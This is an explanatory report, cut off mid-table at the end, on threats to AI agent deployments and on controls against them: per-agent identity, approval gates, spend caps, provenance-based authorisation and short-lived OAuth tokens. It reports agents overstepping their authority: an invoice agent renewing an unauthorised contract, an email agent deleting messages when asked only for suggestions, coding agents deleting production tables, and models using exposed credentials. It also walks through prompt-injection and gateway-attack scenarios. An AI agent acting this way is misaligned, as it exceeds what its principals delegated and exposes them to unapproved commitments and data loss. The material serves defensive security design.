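# Threats to AI agent deployments: silent authority escalation, runaway automation and credential compromise, and the controls against them

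## AI agents, their authority, and the three threats

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. Organisations use agents to process invoices, answer customers, write software and look after servers, and give them accounts, keys and budgets to do this work. This access exposes the organisations to three threats. An agent can come to use more authority than anyone decided to grant it, with no event that prompts a review (silent authority escalation). It can keep working or spending after it has stopped being useful, with no effective limit (runaway automation). The passwords and keys it uses can also be leaked, stolen or misused (credential compromise). The controls discussed here are a separate identity for each agent, approval gates where an action waits for permission, and enforced spending caps.

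### Agents, harnesses, tools and credentials

A language model by itself only reads and writes text. It becomes an agent through a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory and runs its actions. A tool is a function the model can request, such as a mailbox search, a shell command or a payment. In each step, the harness sends the model the goal and a record of previous steps, the model responds with a tool request, and the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the record. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or something stops it. Many tools connect to the harness through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

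The US standards institute, NIST, uses much the same definition. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model and "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. Some agents also start other agents to do parts of a job.

An agent's harness provides no isolation of its own, according to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise*, an August 2026 guide for heads of security. If the harness runs on an employee's laptop, it may run commands and open files there, and the laptop's own controls and the credentials within reach determine what it can access.

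A credential is a secret or signed proof, such as a password, an API key or an access token, that gives its holder access to a system. Systems issue access tokens for limited use and a limited time. Each credential is tied to a principal, which is the person, organisation or program whose permissions the system checks. If an agent uses an employee's login, the system treats the agent as that employee.

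### Credentials and authority

An agent's authority is what somebody has permitted it to do for a task, which can be far narrower than what its credentials make possible. For example, a payment service can check that a credential is genuine, current and valid for payments, but it can't tell from an ordinary credential whether a particular payment is part of the agent's task.

OpenAI illustrates the difference with a hypothetical agent that handles invoices. The agent notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it because invoice processing depends on it. If the company already permits the supplier and the amount is under the transaction limit, the payment service will allow the payment. But a renewal is a contract with legal consequences, and nobody gave the agent the job of signing contracts. An employee would recognise a new commitment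 and ask someone. Conventional payment software would stop, because a renewal matches none of its rules. The agent can work out that renewing helps with its task, and go ahead. The company then has a commitment that nobody authorised, even though every component permitted the payment and there was no attacker, software fault or stolen key.

Restrictions are often lost between the person who sets them and the system that acts. In an example from Wei and Xiong's *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026), a user wants a particular summary sent to Alice. The instruction becomes a credential for sending mail, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid. Each step verifies something, but by the end nothing limits the message to Alice. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the same gap between an agent's ability to call a service and its authorisation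 to make one specific call, for one task, on behalf of one user.

Unauthorized actions can matter even when they do no harm. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with a user who asks an agent which emails they could get rid of. The agent returns its suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of messages, which turn out to be promotions. Zhang and colleagues still consider this a failure, because the user delegated a recommendation and kept the decision. A security team has a more practical reason to care, because the permission that let the agent delete promotions may let it delete the rest of the mailbox, and one harmless outcome is little evidence that the next will be harmless.

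### What a threat model contains

Security teams organise such worries in a threat model. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* reduces the exercise to four questions: what system the team is dealing with, how it could fail or cause harm, how the team will respond, and whether its answers were good enough. A threat in this sense is an action that can cause harm, though some people in security also use the word for the attacker, as Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* points out.

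The threat model for the invoice agent would start with the assets: the company's money, its supplier records, its contracts and the agent's own credentials. It would then list what can go wrong with each, who or what could cause it, and which controls guard against it. Finally, it would describe the remaining risk. For example, a forged invoice that looks routine and falls below every threshold might still get through, and the company has to decide whether to accept that risk.

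Agents can exceed their authority even when no attacker is involved. An attacker can plant text in an invoice that the agent then follows as an instruction (prompt injection), but NIST lists two other causes alongside such hostile data: models in which someone has deliberately placed a backdoor, and uncompromised models that misbehave anyway. Zhang and colleagues ran four models in three harnesses on 286 tasks, and the agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In matched comparisons, they did so more often under ordinary work pressures (23.5%) than under malicious injected text (17.6%). These are not rates for everyday use, because the tasks derive from real cases in which agents had overstepped and the test environment deliberately left the forbidden action available, but the comparison is still evidence against a threat model that includes only attackers.

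Bad configuration can itself cause an incident. In *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026) report an anonymised case from their work at a security vendor. Three developers had switched off the approval prompts on their coding agents because the prompts slowed them down, and their machines held credentials that could reach production databases. During legitimate debugging, two of the agents deleted production tables. The developers had meant to rebuild these temporary tables, and the company lost no data, but the set-up had no way to distinguish temporary tables from critical ones before deletion. Every component worked as documented. Salomon and colleagues have not released the underlying records, so the case shows how such an exposure can arise, but not how common it is.

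OpenAI lists eight classes of attack and failure for teams to test:

- Prompt injection, which leads the agent to change records, send information or otherwise act outside its task.
- Tool misuse and excessive agency, in which approved capabilities combine into a business effect that nobody intended.
- Identity and delegation abuse, in which an agent gets into systems or completes actions with stolen or excessive authority.
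- Supply-chain compromise, in which a subverted or changing integration brings in unsafe behaviour.
- Context and memory poisoning, in which a harmful influence persists from one task or user to the next.
- Disclosure of sensitive data outside an approved boundary.
- Runaway or cascading execution, in which repeated actions disrupt services, run up costs or spread errors.
- Tampering with controls and audit records.

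The list mixes causes with effects. Prompt injection, a subverted integration and a poisoned memory are causes, and any of them could lead to unauthorised actions, endless work or a stolen key. Disclosure is a harmful effect. Silent authority escalation is closest to tool misuse, but it also covers the "excessive" half of identity and delegation abuse, while the "stolen" half belongs to credential compromise.

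### Reach, blast radius and completed effects

An agent's reach is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can send things to. Its blast radius is the harm still possible with the enforced controls in place. An instruction in the agent's prompt is not an enforced control, because it may guide the agent's behaviour but does not contain it. OpenAI adds a narrower measure, the maximum completed effect, which is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before a person or another system has to make an independent decision.

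Suppose an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies. It has wide reach because it reads sensitive records and prepares messages to outsiders. Requiring a person to approve each message reduces the maximum effect the agent can complete on its own. Approval only partly reduces the blast radius, because the agent has still read the records and the information may leave by another permitted route.

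An agent may also attempt a harmful action without completing it. OpenAI describes a coding agent assigned to fix a bug in a repository that contains instructions to install an unapproved component and disable a security test. The agent may well try to follow them. If the repository's rules block the change, the agent has wasted time and perhaps proposed something harmful, but nothing has reached production.

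In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) measured the compromise of an agent separately from its consequences. Five small language models worked through 128 hand-written scenarios with malicious instructions in the material they retrieved. Each time a model chose an action, the test system submitted the same request under a broad credential and under three arrangements that limited the agent to the actions and resources of its task. The models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks. Under the broad credential, 1,649 of them ran and the other 405 failed for reasons unrelated to task limits. None ran under any of the three narrower arrangements. Because the requests were identical and only the service's response differed, this is good evidence that limits enforced at the service can contain an agent that tries to act outside its task. It is weaker evidence about ordinary deployments,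 because Hagverdiyev supplied the correct limits for every task in advance, and a company would have to work them out for itself.

### The three threats

Silent authority escalation involves rights an agent already has, whereas privilege escalation usually means that an attacker exploits a flaw to gain new ones. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines a closely related threat, "semantic privilege escalation", as a sequence of individually authorised tool calls whose combined effect exceeds the scope that anyone intended. Checking each call separately cannot detect it. The survey treats this as an attack, but the invoice agent exceeds its intended scope without an attacker. An agent's authority can also outgrow its intended scope over time. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written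 with five agencies from allied countries, gives the example of a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. The organisation reviews that access only once, at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs, and an intruder who compromises one minor tool inherits all of that agent's privileges.

Runaway automation can begin with a small fault. In another scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, a flaw in the coordinating software makes a group of agents repeatedly replan and hand each other vague subtasks until the calls and messages strain the system. Each pass also costs money. Limits on single agents may not help much because, as Wei and Xiong point out, two agents with permission for one purchase each will buy two.

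Credential compromise is the theft, leak or misuse of any credential that an agent holds or can reach. The danger grows with the number of accounts the agent can access. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, told NIST that agent frameworks commonly acquire broad credentials that never expire, so whoever takes over the agent also takes over every account those credentials open.

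The threats overlap. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) classifies spending beyond a budget and acting after the allowed time has run out as elevation of privilege, along with using a permission that nobody granted. This is reasonable, since a budget is a grant of authority. There is still a practical reason to treat runaway automation separately, which is that a cap can end a loop without anyone having to decide whether the agent had authority for the work.

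### What each control should do

Identity separation gives each agent its own identity and narrow credentials, separate from those of its user and other agents. It applies the rule of least privilege, under which a program holds only the permissions its task needs. An approval gate holds an action until an independent person or program allows it. A spend cap is an enforced limit on money, calls, time or model tokens (the units of text that a model reads or writes and a provider bills for), so it must stop further spending, not just send an email alert.

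| Threat | Identity separation | Approval gates | Spend caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent authority escalation | Narrow credentials block actions outside the agent's permissions, but they cannot tell whether a permitted action belongs to the task. | A gate puts a new commitment before an independent decision-maker, but it cannot undo what the agent has already read or catch an action that nobody thought to gate. | A cap limits how much an agent can spend without authority, but it cannot make a payment below the limit an authorised one. |
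| Runaway automation | A separate identity shows which agent is looping and lets operators cut off that agent alone, but it cannot stop the agent from repeating what its credentials allow. | A gate halts a loop that reaches a gated action, but it cannot stop the model calls and searches that need no approval. | A cap ends the work at a fixed amount, but it cannot tell useful work from useless work or count spending that passes through another account. |
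| Credential compromise | Narrow, short-lived credentials reduce what a thief can reach and for how long, but they cannot prevent the theft or the misuse that fits within their scope. | A gate at the affected system can hold up a thief's most damaging actions, but it cannot protect a route that bypasses it or guarantee that the approver sees through a false request. | A cap on the stolen credential limits the bill a thief can run up, but it cannot protect data, which costs little to copy. |

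Each cell makes a claim about a control that works as intended, and evidence could overturn any of these claims. If agents with narrow credentials completed unauthorised actions as often as agents with broad ones, the case for identity separation would mostly fail. Approval gates depend on approvers refusing bad requests and on requests describing the situation truthfully. In the experiments in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026), a request can carry every signature the policy requires and still rest on a false claim. Spend caps have to take effect before the money is spent. A log written after an action helps an auditor but does not prevent an irreversible effect, a limit that *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes of monitoring in general.

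One of these threats can also lead to another. Suppose a developer leaves the key to a cloud account in a shared file. An agent on a routine job reaches the limits of its permissions, finds the key and uses it. This first step has happened in practice. CX Today's *The AI Agent Security Risks CX Leaders Need to Address* reports that OpenAI found its models using publicly exposed credentials for accounts on other services. The agent now has access that nobody decided to give it, and its requests look authorized to the cloud provider because the key is valid. Then the job fails and the agent keeps retrying, starting more paid machines each time. The company has capped the agent's own budget, but the charges go to the cloud account, which has no cap. When somebody notices, they have to stop the agent and also revoke its access, which OpenAI treats as separate operations. Work already under way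 may continue after the key is revoked, and if they only stop the agent, the key stays valid for anyone else who finds it.

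## Formal accounts of how an agent gains authority

Computer scientists studied programs that misuse their permissions long before AI agents existed. Much of their work on access control, which deals with who may do what, applies directly to agents. The main complication is that an agent decides what to do partly from the text it reads, which anybody may have written.

Papers on access control often use "authority" for the power to access a resource. In this sense, an agent has authority over whatever its credentials let it access, whether or not anyone has permitted that access.

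### Least privilege and complete mediation

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out design principles for multi-user computers, including least privilege and complete mediation. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object, so the system needs a reliable way to identify the principal behind each request.

A user might ask an agent with their full email permissions to summarize the morning's messages. One of them might come from a stranger and tell the agent to forward a contract to an outside address. Under least privilege, the agent would have permission only to read the morning's messages, so the forwarding would fail even if the stranger's text misled the model. The same limit would contain an accidental error. But an hour later the user will want the agent to send a reply, so most users would leave the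 permission to send in place.

Complete mediation helps less here. The mail server checks the forwarding request, but the credential is genuine and the server has no record that a stranger prompted the request. To the server, it looks the same as a user forwarding their own contract.

### The confused deputy and ambient authority

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an early case of this kind. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, offered its customers a compiler that could write debugging output to a file they named. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, but that directory also held the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory,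 and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own directory permission, and could not indicate which one it meant to use for which file. He calls such a program a confused deputy. Checking file names would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users might have good reasons to write there. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between their two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

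Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a resource and give access to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no capability for the billing file could not direct the compiler to it.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, use the term ambient authority for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to doors that have no keys and open by themselves for anyone allowed through. The email agent has ambient authority. The stranger's text names the contract and the outside address, and the user's account supplies the permission. Agents in the cloud often have even more ambient authority. According to *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026), they inherit credentials, network access and execution rights from their environment, and these carry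 over to every tool they call.

Capabilities would also help the email agent. If it held only the capabilities to read the morning's messages and reply to a particular colleague, the stranger's text could not make it send anything to an outside address. But Hardy's compiler was ordinary code, so its programmers could specify in advance that statistics went to one file and debugging output to another. An agent's model makes these choices at each step, from a record that mixes the user's request with the stranger's text. If a task requires access to both the contract and an outside address, the model may still combine them in a way the user never wanted.

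### Definitions of escalation for agents

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines escalation as an agent taking any action outside *T_q*, the minimal set of actions needed to fulfil a user's request *q*. An action is a tool call or a message to another agent, including all its arguments.

If a user asks when a meeting starts, *T_q* might contain a single calendar lookup. An agent that also opens the user's mailbox has escalated, even if the mailbox permissions allow it and nothing bad happens. An agent that sends the right message to the wrong person has also escalated, because the arguments of a tool call count too.

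This definition captures the idea of exceeding a task well, but it is hard to apply. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that *T_q* comes from an imagined oracle and is often unknown in advance. It may also not be unique, since a meeting time could be in both the calendar and an email. The definition also follows the user's intent rather than their rights. Read literally, it would not treat looking up a colleague's salary as escalation if an employee had asked the agent to do so.

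The paper's defence, SEAgent, labels agents, tools and databases with security attributes, tracks how information moves between them, and applies prewritten policies instead of trying to calculate *T_q*. It stopped every attack in the paper's benchmarks. That supports using labels and policies, but a company would still have to decide what its policies should forbid.

To limit the scope of their work, Ji and colleagues assume that agents escalate only when an adversary prompts them. The adversary's input can arrive through a user's request, a tool's output, a database, a message from another agent, or an untrusted third-party agent. This assumption is too optimistic as a general description of agents. The agents that Zhang and colleagues studied exceeded their authority more often under ordinary work pressures than under malicious text, and *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) examines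 whether agents choose more powerful tools than they need on their own.

In semantic privilege escalation, as *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* defines it, only the combined effect of the calls is out of scope. Suppose a support agent may read customer records, because it answers questions about orders, and may send external messages, because it deals with a courier company:

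| What the agent does | Check on each call | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|
| Messages the courier, then reads the customer records | Both allowed | Within scope, because the message left before the agent had the records |
| Reads the customer records, then sends the courier one parcel number | Both allowed | Within scope, because the courier needs the number |
| Reads the customer records, then sends the courier the whole customer list | Both allowed | Outside scope, because an outsider now has the list |

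To tell these cases apart, a system has to record what the agent has read and work out whether the message contains it. It could block external messages once the agent has read any customer records, but this would also stop the agent from sending the parcel number. Somebody still has to specify the intended scope, which is much the same problem as specifying *T_q*.

The permissions may also be spread over several agents. Ji and colleagues describe a precedent on Android phones, where one app with access to email credentials passes them to another with internet access. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes analysing at design time how the permissions of a company's agents could combine dangerously.

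Sometimes the combination does harm without any message leaving the company. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of an assistant that infers a relationship from a calendar, location data, email and contacts, though it is not stated in any of them. Proposed remedies include labels on data, limits on queries and human approval for sensitive conclusions, but none is an established solution.

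### Conflux: permission from everyone who influenced an action

*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) defines an action as privilege escalation if anyone who influenced it lacks permission to perform it when it runs. Formally, action *a* at time *t* is an escalation if *P_t(u, a)* is false for some principal *u* who influenced it, where *P_t* is the organisation's table of permissions at time *t*. The definition does not depend on the user's intent or require anyone to decide whether a piece of text is malicious.

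They also argue that a defence needs information from outside the model. Suppose an agent reads the same words in two runs, written by an authorised manager in one and by an attacker in the other. A deterministic filter that sees only the words has to give the same answer both times, so it either lets the attacker through or blocks the manager. A record of who wrote the words would separate the two cases. But permissions alone can't determine which of two allowed actions will complete the task, so the model still has to propose the actions.

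Conflux is a design for enforcing this definition. It works as follows:

1. The system records the authors of everything the agent reads. If a document has no recorded author, its origin counts as unknown.
2. Each time the agent reads something, the system adds the authors to a list of people who have influenced the run. Anything the agent produces inherits the whole list.
3. When the model proposes an action, the system adds the people behind any arguments that matter for permission, such as the target or the recipient.
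4. The system allows the action only if every person on the list has permission to perform it. It refuses if the list is empty or contains an unknown origin. Separate checks on reading, visibility, consent and argument values can block the action too, but they cannot allow one that the permissions forbid.
5. The system issues a certificate for that exact action, list and version of the policy, and checks it again immediately before the action runs.

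For a list of people *X*, the allowed actions are the intersection of what each person may do:

*Permitted(X) = {a : P(u, a) holds for every u in X}*

Adding someone to *X* can shrink this set but never enlarge it. If a stranger's email tells the agent to delete a folder, the stranger joins *X*, and the deletion fails because the stranger has no permission to delete the user's folders.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that no action with an external effect escalates privilege under this rule, provided that five conditions hold:

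- **Mediation.** Every action covered by the rule passes through the system and runs only if all of its checks allow it.
- **Accurate provenance.** The system records everything that influenced the model's proposal or the action, and who supplied it. This includes whatever selected the tool, the recipient or the next step, and any intermediary that controlled which messages reached the model. A document derived from others keeps all of their authors.
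- **Conformance.** The running software really does apply the intersection rule.
- **Binding and rechecking.** The action that runs is the one the system approved, and the system rechecks it against current permissions. The permissions cannot change between this check and the action, or the action fails if they do.
- **A known, non-empty list.** The system can name at least one influencing principal, and no influence has an unknown origin.

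The proof follows the definition closely. Accurate provenance ensures that the list includes everyone who influenced the action, mediation and conformance ensure that each of them has permission, and the recheck ensures that they still have it when the action runs. Most of the difficulty is therefore in meeting these conditions. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt regard accurate provenance as the most contestable.

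For example, Ava works in accounts and may pay suppliers, while Ben works in the warehouse and may not. If Ava types in the payee and the amount, the list is {Ava} and the payment goes through. If she instead asks the agent to pay the amount in Ben's delivery note, the list is {Ava, Ben} and the system blocks the payment, whether the note is honest or Ben has hidden an instruction in it to pay his own account.

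This seriously limits some of the most obvious uses of agents. A supplier writes its own invoices but has no permission to make payments from its customer's account, so the rule, applied strictly, would stop an agent from paying any invoice it had read. Ava might want to give Ben permission for this one payment. Conflux includes a design for such limited delegation, but the running system doesn't support it yet, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

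If Ava has also asked for a payment that doesn't depend on Ben's note, the agent can satisfy the rule by making that payment before reading the note, or by reading the note in an isolated branch. But if the payment amount comes from the note, no ordering will satisfy the rule. The benchmark runs so far involve only reading, so it is unknown how much useful work Conflux would block in practice.

The provenance condition can fail in ordinary ways. If Ava copies text from an attacker's document into a new one, and the system records only Ava as the author, the attacker disappears from the list. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also describe an attacker who controls a gateway that carries messages to the agent. Suppose Ava requests a payment and the finance director cancels it. The attacker lets the request through but holds back the cancellation. Every message the agent receives is correctly attributed,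 but the attacker has still determined what the agent does.

Some harmful actions remain possible even when every condition holds. If Ben did have permission to make payments, he could put his own bank details in the note and the intersection rule would allow the payment, because the rule doesn't check whether the payee or amount is right. A separate policy on the payment's arguments might catch this. The rule also has little effect on an agent that oversteps by itself. Suppose Ava may sign contracts, and her invoice agent renews a subscription without being asked. The system allows the renewal because only Ava is on the list. Ji and colleagues' definition would count this as escalation if someone had worked out beforehand which actions the task required.

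The theorem doesn't cover the support agent's message to the courier either. Conflux treats messages as disclosures and handles them only through its visibility and consent checks, which have no comparable guarantee.

### Authority that is valid when granted but not when used

Permissions can change between a check and the action it was meant to control. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation partly addresses this problem by requiring a system that stores the result of a check to update that result when permissions change. Security engineers call the failure to do so a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

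*Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, applies the idea to the reason for a permission as well as the permission itself. Suppose a manager gives an agent access to supplier data so that it can prepare a tender. The tender closes, but nobody tells the agent, and it keeps collecting data with a credential that is still valid. Bucci and colleagues call this ghost execution. Automatic renewal of the credential makes this worse, because it extends access without anyone checking whether the job still exists. Conflux's final check would stop the agent if the manager had lost the relevant permission, but it would not detect that the tender was over.

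They want systems to check authority when an action happens, and to refuse the action if they cannot establish the authority's current state. Emergency systems may need to allow the action instead, but their designers should have to justify that choice. A request and a revocation can happen at the same time, so some race between them is unavoidable. The approval also has to be tied to the specific request. In one deployment that Bucci and colleagues describe, the system signed the permission and the request separately, and an adversary attached a different request to a valid permission. Using a single signature for both fixed the problem.

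Access can be revocable even after an agent has passed it on. Miller and colleagues describe how Alice can give Bob revocable access to a resource. She gives him access to an intermediary that forwards his requests, and keeps control of the intermediary. When she switches it off, Bob loses access, and so does anyone he shared his access with. This is useful once somebody has decided to end the access, but in the tender example nobody had.

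Bucci and colleagues also propose checking whether the person behind an agent can still supervise it. They distinguish people who are available, temporarily unavailable, impaired, unresponsive and permanently incapacitated. If the user was impaired, the agent could continue with work they had already approved but would not accept new instructions. If the user became unresponsive, control would pass to someone designated in advance. This addresses a gap, since an agent can keep working long after its user has stopped paying attention. But a system would have to infer the person's state from signals such as responsiveness, and a wrong inference could lock a competent person out of their own agent. The draft leaves open who should have the power to make this judgement.

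### Making an agent's planner pay for authority

An agent needs different permissions for different tasks, so any fixed set will be too broad for some tasks or too narrow for others. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, give the example of a coding assistant whose user asks it to summarise the open issues in one software repository. The task needs two read-only tools, but a common type of broad credential gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. A credential limited to reading that one repository would be safer, but it would be too narrow for the next task if that task were to fix a fault in the code.

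One proposal, elastic least privilege, gives the agent a small baseline of permissions at no cost. The agent can borrow more within limits set by its owner (the "envelope"), and each loan expires automatically. A "ceiling" forbids some combinations of permissions altogether. The agent pays for extra permissions by the minute from a budget that gradually refills. The planner, the part of the agent that chooses actions, is given these costs and can return a permission early to save money. A 2004 report had already proposed priced access for people in the US intelligence community.

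The cost per minute is

*ρ = s × Σ h·w*

where the sum runs over the borrowed permissions. The weight *w* reflects the power of each permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier *s* rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. In the main example, the agent may not combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside. With one of these present *s* is 1.5, with two it is 3, and the system refuses the third at any price.

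Suppose the coding assistant has read public issues, which count as untrusted input, and now has to fix a fault. Reading the code costs 1.5 units a minute. Writing to the public repository adds an outside channel, so holding both permissions costs 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, or about 14 after a small surcharge for the repeated request. If the assistant reads for six minutes, then holds both permissions for six more and returns them, it pays 93 units. Requesting both for 20 minutes at the start would cost 240 units.

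The budget also limits an agent's total borrowed authority. Over any period, the sum of each borrowed permission's weight multiplied by the time the agent holds it cannot exceed the starting budget plus refills and any top-ups the owner approves. With a budget of 600 units and a refill of 5 units a minute, the limit for an hour is 900 units, enough to hold five write permissions for the full hour. Delays in revoking access can push the total slightly higher.

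Parkinson and colleagues simulated an attack in which a public issue contains instructions for the agent to collect and publish its user's private code. The agent gained access to eight private repositories, for 11 to 18 minutes each, before the budget ran out. The ceiling blocked both of the agent's attempts to publish, including one after its access to the private code had ended, because the system keeps a record of what the session has handled. They chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the simulation is not evidence of how well the mechanism would work in practice.

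In this scenario the ceiling prevented the leak, and the budget only limited what the agent could read. A budget is poor protection against disclosure because copying a secret can take seconds. The company could use the same kind of ceiling to stop the support agent from sending out its customer list, by prohibiting any session from combining customer records with an outside channel. But this would also stop the agent from sending a parcel number after reading the records. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with legitimate transfers of private code to a public repository, which would need an exception from the owner or a trusted process for cleaning the data.

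These guarantees hold only if every route to a resource passes through the system that issues the permissions. A tool with its own stored credential would bypass both the ceiling and the budget. The system also needs correct labels for what is sensitive, untrusted or external. An attacker could stop the agent's legitimate work by exhausting the budget.

The ceiling and the exposure limit do not depend on the planner's cooperation, but the hoped-for change in its choices does. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested a simpler version of this idea by telling planners how much privilege each tool carried. The planners became less likely to choose an over-privileged tool prematurely, but most still turned to one after the standard tools failed. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege worked best. This is some evidence that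 planners respond to such information, though a running charge and a budget that can run out might affect them differently.

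## How separate identities and short-lived credentials work

Most of the rules above work only if the system receiving a request can identify, from the agent's credential, which agent sent it and for whom. An agent may use its user's login, share a service account (an account for software rather than a person) with other agents, or have its own identity and act on behalf of a named user.

### Three ways to give an agent access

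Suppose Ava, who works in accounts, asks an agent to check one supplier's invoices against the company's orders.

| Arrangement | What the log shows | What a thief gains | What the company can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses Ava's login | Ava's name on every action, whether she or the agent took it | Everything Ava can do in every system that accepts her login | Ava's login, which locks her out too |
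| Twenty agents share a service account | The account's name, but not which agent acted or for whom | Every permission that any of the twenty agents needs | The shared credential, which cuts off all twenty agents |
| The agent has its own identity and acts for Ava | Both the agent and Ava | Whatever the stolen credential lets that agent do for Ava | That agent's access, or Ava's grant to it, without affecting anyone else |

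*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, classes an agent with Ava's login as impersonating her. It reserves the term "delegation" for an agent that keeps its own identity and openly represents her.

Companies have practical reasons for sharing accounts among agents. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an exploratory proposal, describes platforms where employees create a new agent for each chat channel or software project. The employee who creates an agent usually can't issue credentials for the services it will use, so the company gives all its agents the same credential.

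Separate identities do not narrow the agents' permissions. If the company gives each of the twenty agents its own identity but leaves them all with the same broad access, its logs show which agent took each action and it can cut off one agent at a time, but a thief who steals one agent's credential gets as much access as before.

### A delegated request, step by step

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used framework for giving a program limited access to a service without giving it the user's password. An authorization server issues access tokens, and a resource server, which holds the data, accepts them. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, explain how to combine OAuth with other existing standards for use by agents. With token exchange, Ava's request could proceed as follows:

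1. **The runtime proves what it is.** The runtime is the running copy of the agent's software. Kasselman and colleagues treat it as a workload, meaning a running program that needs its own identity. A provisioning service checks evidence such as which software is running and where. It then issues a short-lived credential that ties the agent's unique identifier to a cryptographic key. In the stronger formats the agent must also sign with that key, so a thief who copies only the credential can't use it.
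2. **The task gets a user and a scope.** Ava signs in to the authorization server in her browser and approves read access to the supplier's invoices. The server gives the agent a code, which the agent redeems for an access token after proving its own identity. The agent never handles Ava's password. OpenAI recommends giving the task its own credential, bound to both the runtime and the user.
3. **The agent exchanges this grant for a narrower one.** It sends the authorization server one credential that represents Ava and another that represents itself, and names the service and permissions it wants. If both credentials are valid and the server's policy allows the request, the server issues a new access token.
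4. **The resource server checks the access token.** It verifies who issued it, whether it is meant for this service, whether it has expired and whether it covers the request. It can also apply its own rules about what this agent may do for Ava.
5. **The access token expires.** In one of the standard's examples, this happens after 60 seconds. To continue, the agent has to request another, and the authorization server can refuse if Ava has withdrawn her grant.

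The access token from the third step might contain these fields:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` | Ava | The person whose authority the agent is using |
| `act` | Invoice agent 7 | The program that is acting |
| `aud` | Invoice store | The service that should accept the access token |
| `scope` | Read this supplier's invoices | The permitted actions |
| `exp` | 10:15 | The time at which it expires |

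Token exchange can still result in impersonation. If the agent sends only Ava's credential, the server may issue an access token that names only Ava. Requests can also be broader than they look. An agent that asks for read and write permission at both the invoice store and the payment service is requesting all four combinations, even if it only needs to read invoices and write payments. And if the server doesn't require programs to authenticate themselves, a thief can exchange one stolen credential for others.

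Proposals differ on where to record the agent's name. Kasselman and colleagues put it in the `client_id` field, which identifies the program registered with the authorization server. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, objects that one registration may cover many agents. If a vendor registers its product once and runs a thousand agents under that registration, they all share one `client_id`, and the log, like one for a shared account, does little to show which agent acted. McGuinness would name the acting agent in the `act` field and have resource servers consider the user and agent together.

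The hardest problem is in the second step, where somebody has to work out which permissions Ava's request needs. Kasselman and colleagues leave this outside their framework. It is similar to finding *T_q*, the minimal set of actions for a task. If the chosen permissions are too broad, every later check will enforce the wrong limit.

### The status of the IETF draft

Kasselman and colleagues wrote their framework as a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The six authors work at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. They propose no new protocol. At a June 2026 meeting of WIMSE, the IETF's working group on workload identity, Pieter Kasselman argued that AI is software and that people tend to invent new "AI" protocols when they could find and fill the gaps in existing standards, according to the minutes (*WIMSE Interim*,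 2026).

Several people supported the draft at the group's July meeting, but IETF minutes also record an objection that it conflated definitions, and one participant doubted that all agents are workloads. The group had adopted the draft by 9 September, and the IETF now lists Kasselman and colleagues' original, draft-klrc-aiagent-auth, as replaced by draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The group has now taken over the work, but the draft is not a standard and its text may still change considerably.

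### What a thief can do with each credential

The company's invoice store might hold 50,000 documents, with 1,000 from each of 50 suppliers. A thief steals a credential just after it is issued and can copy 20 documents a second. The table compares a 90-day key for the whole account with a 15-minute access token for one supplier's folder, and adds the two combinations in between:

| | Whole account | One supplier's folder |
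|---|---|---|
| **Valid for 90 days** | All 50,000 documents in about 42 minutes, then every new document until the key expires | All 1,000 documents in 50 seconds, then every new document in the folder |
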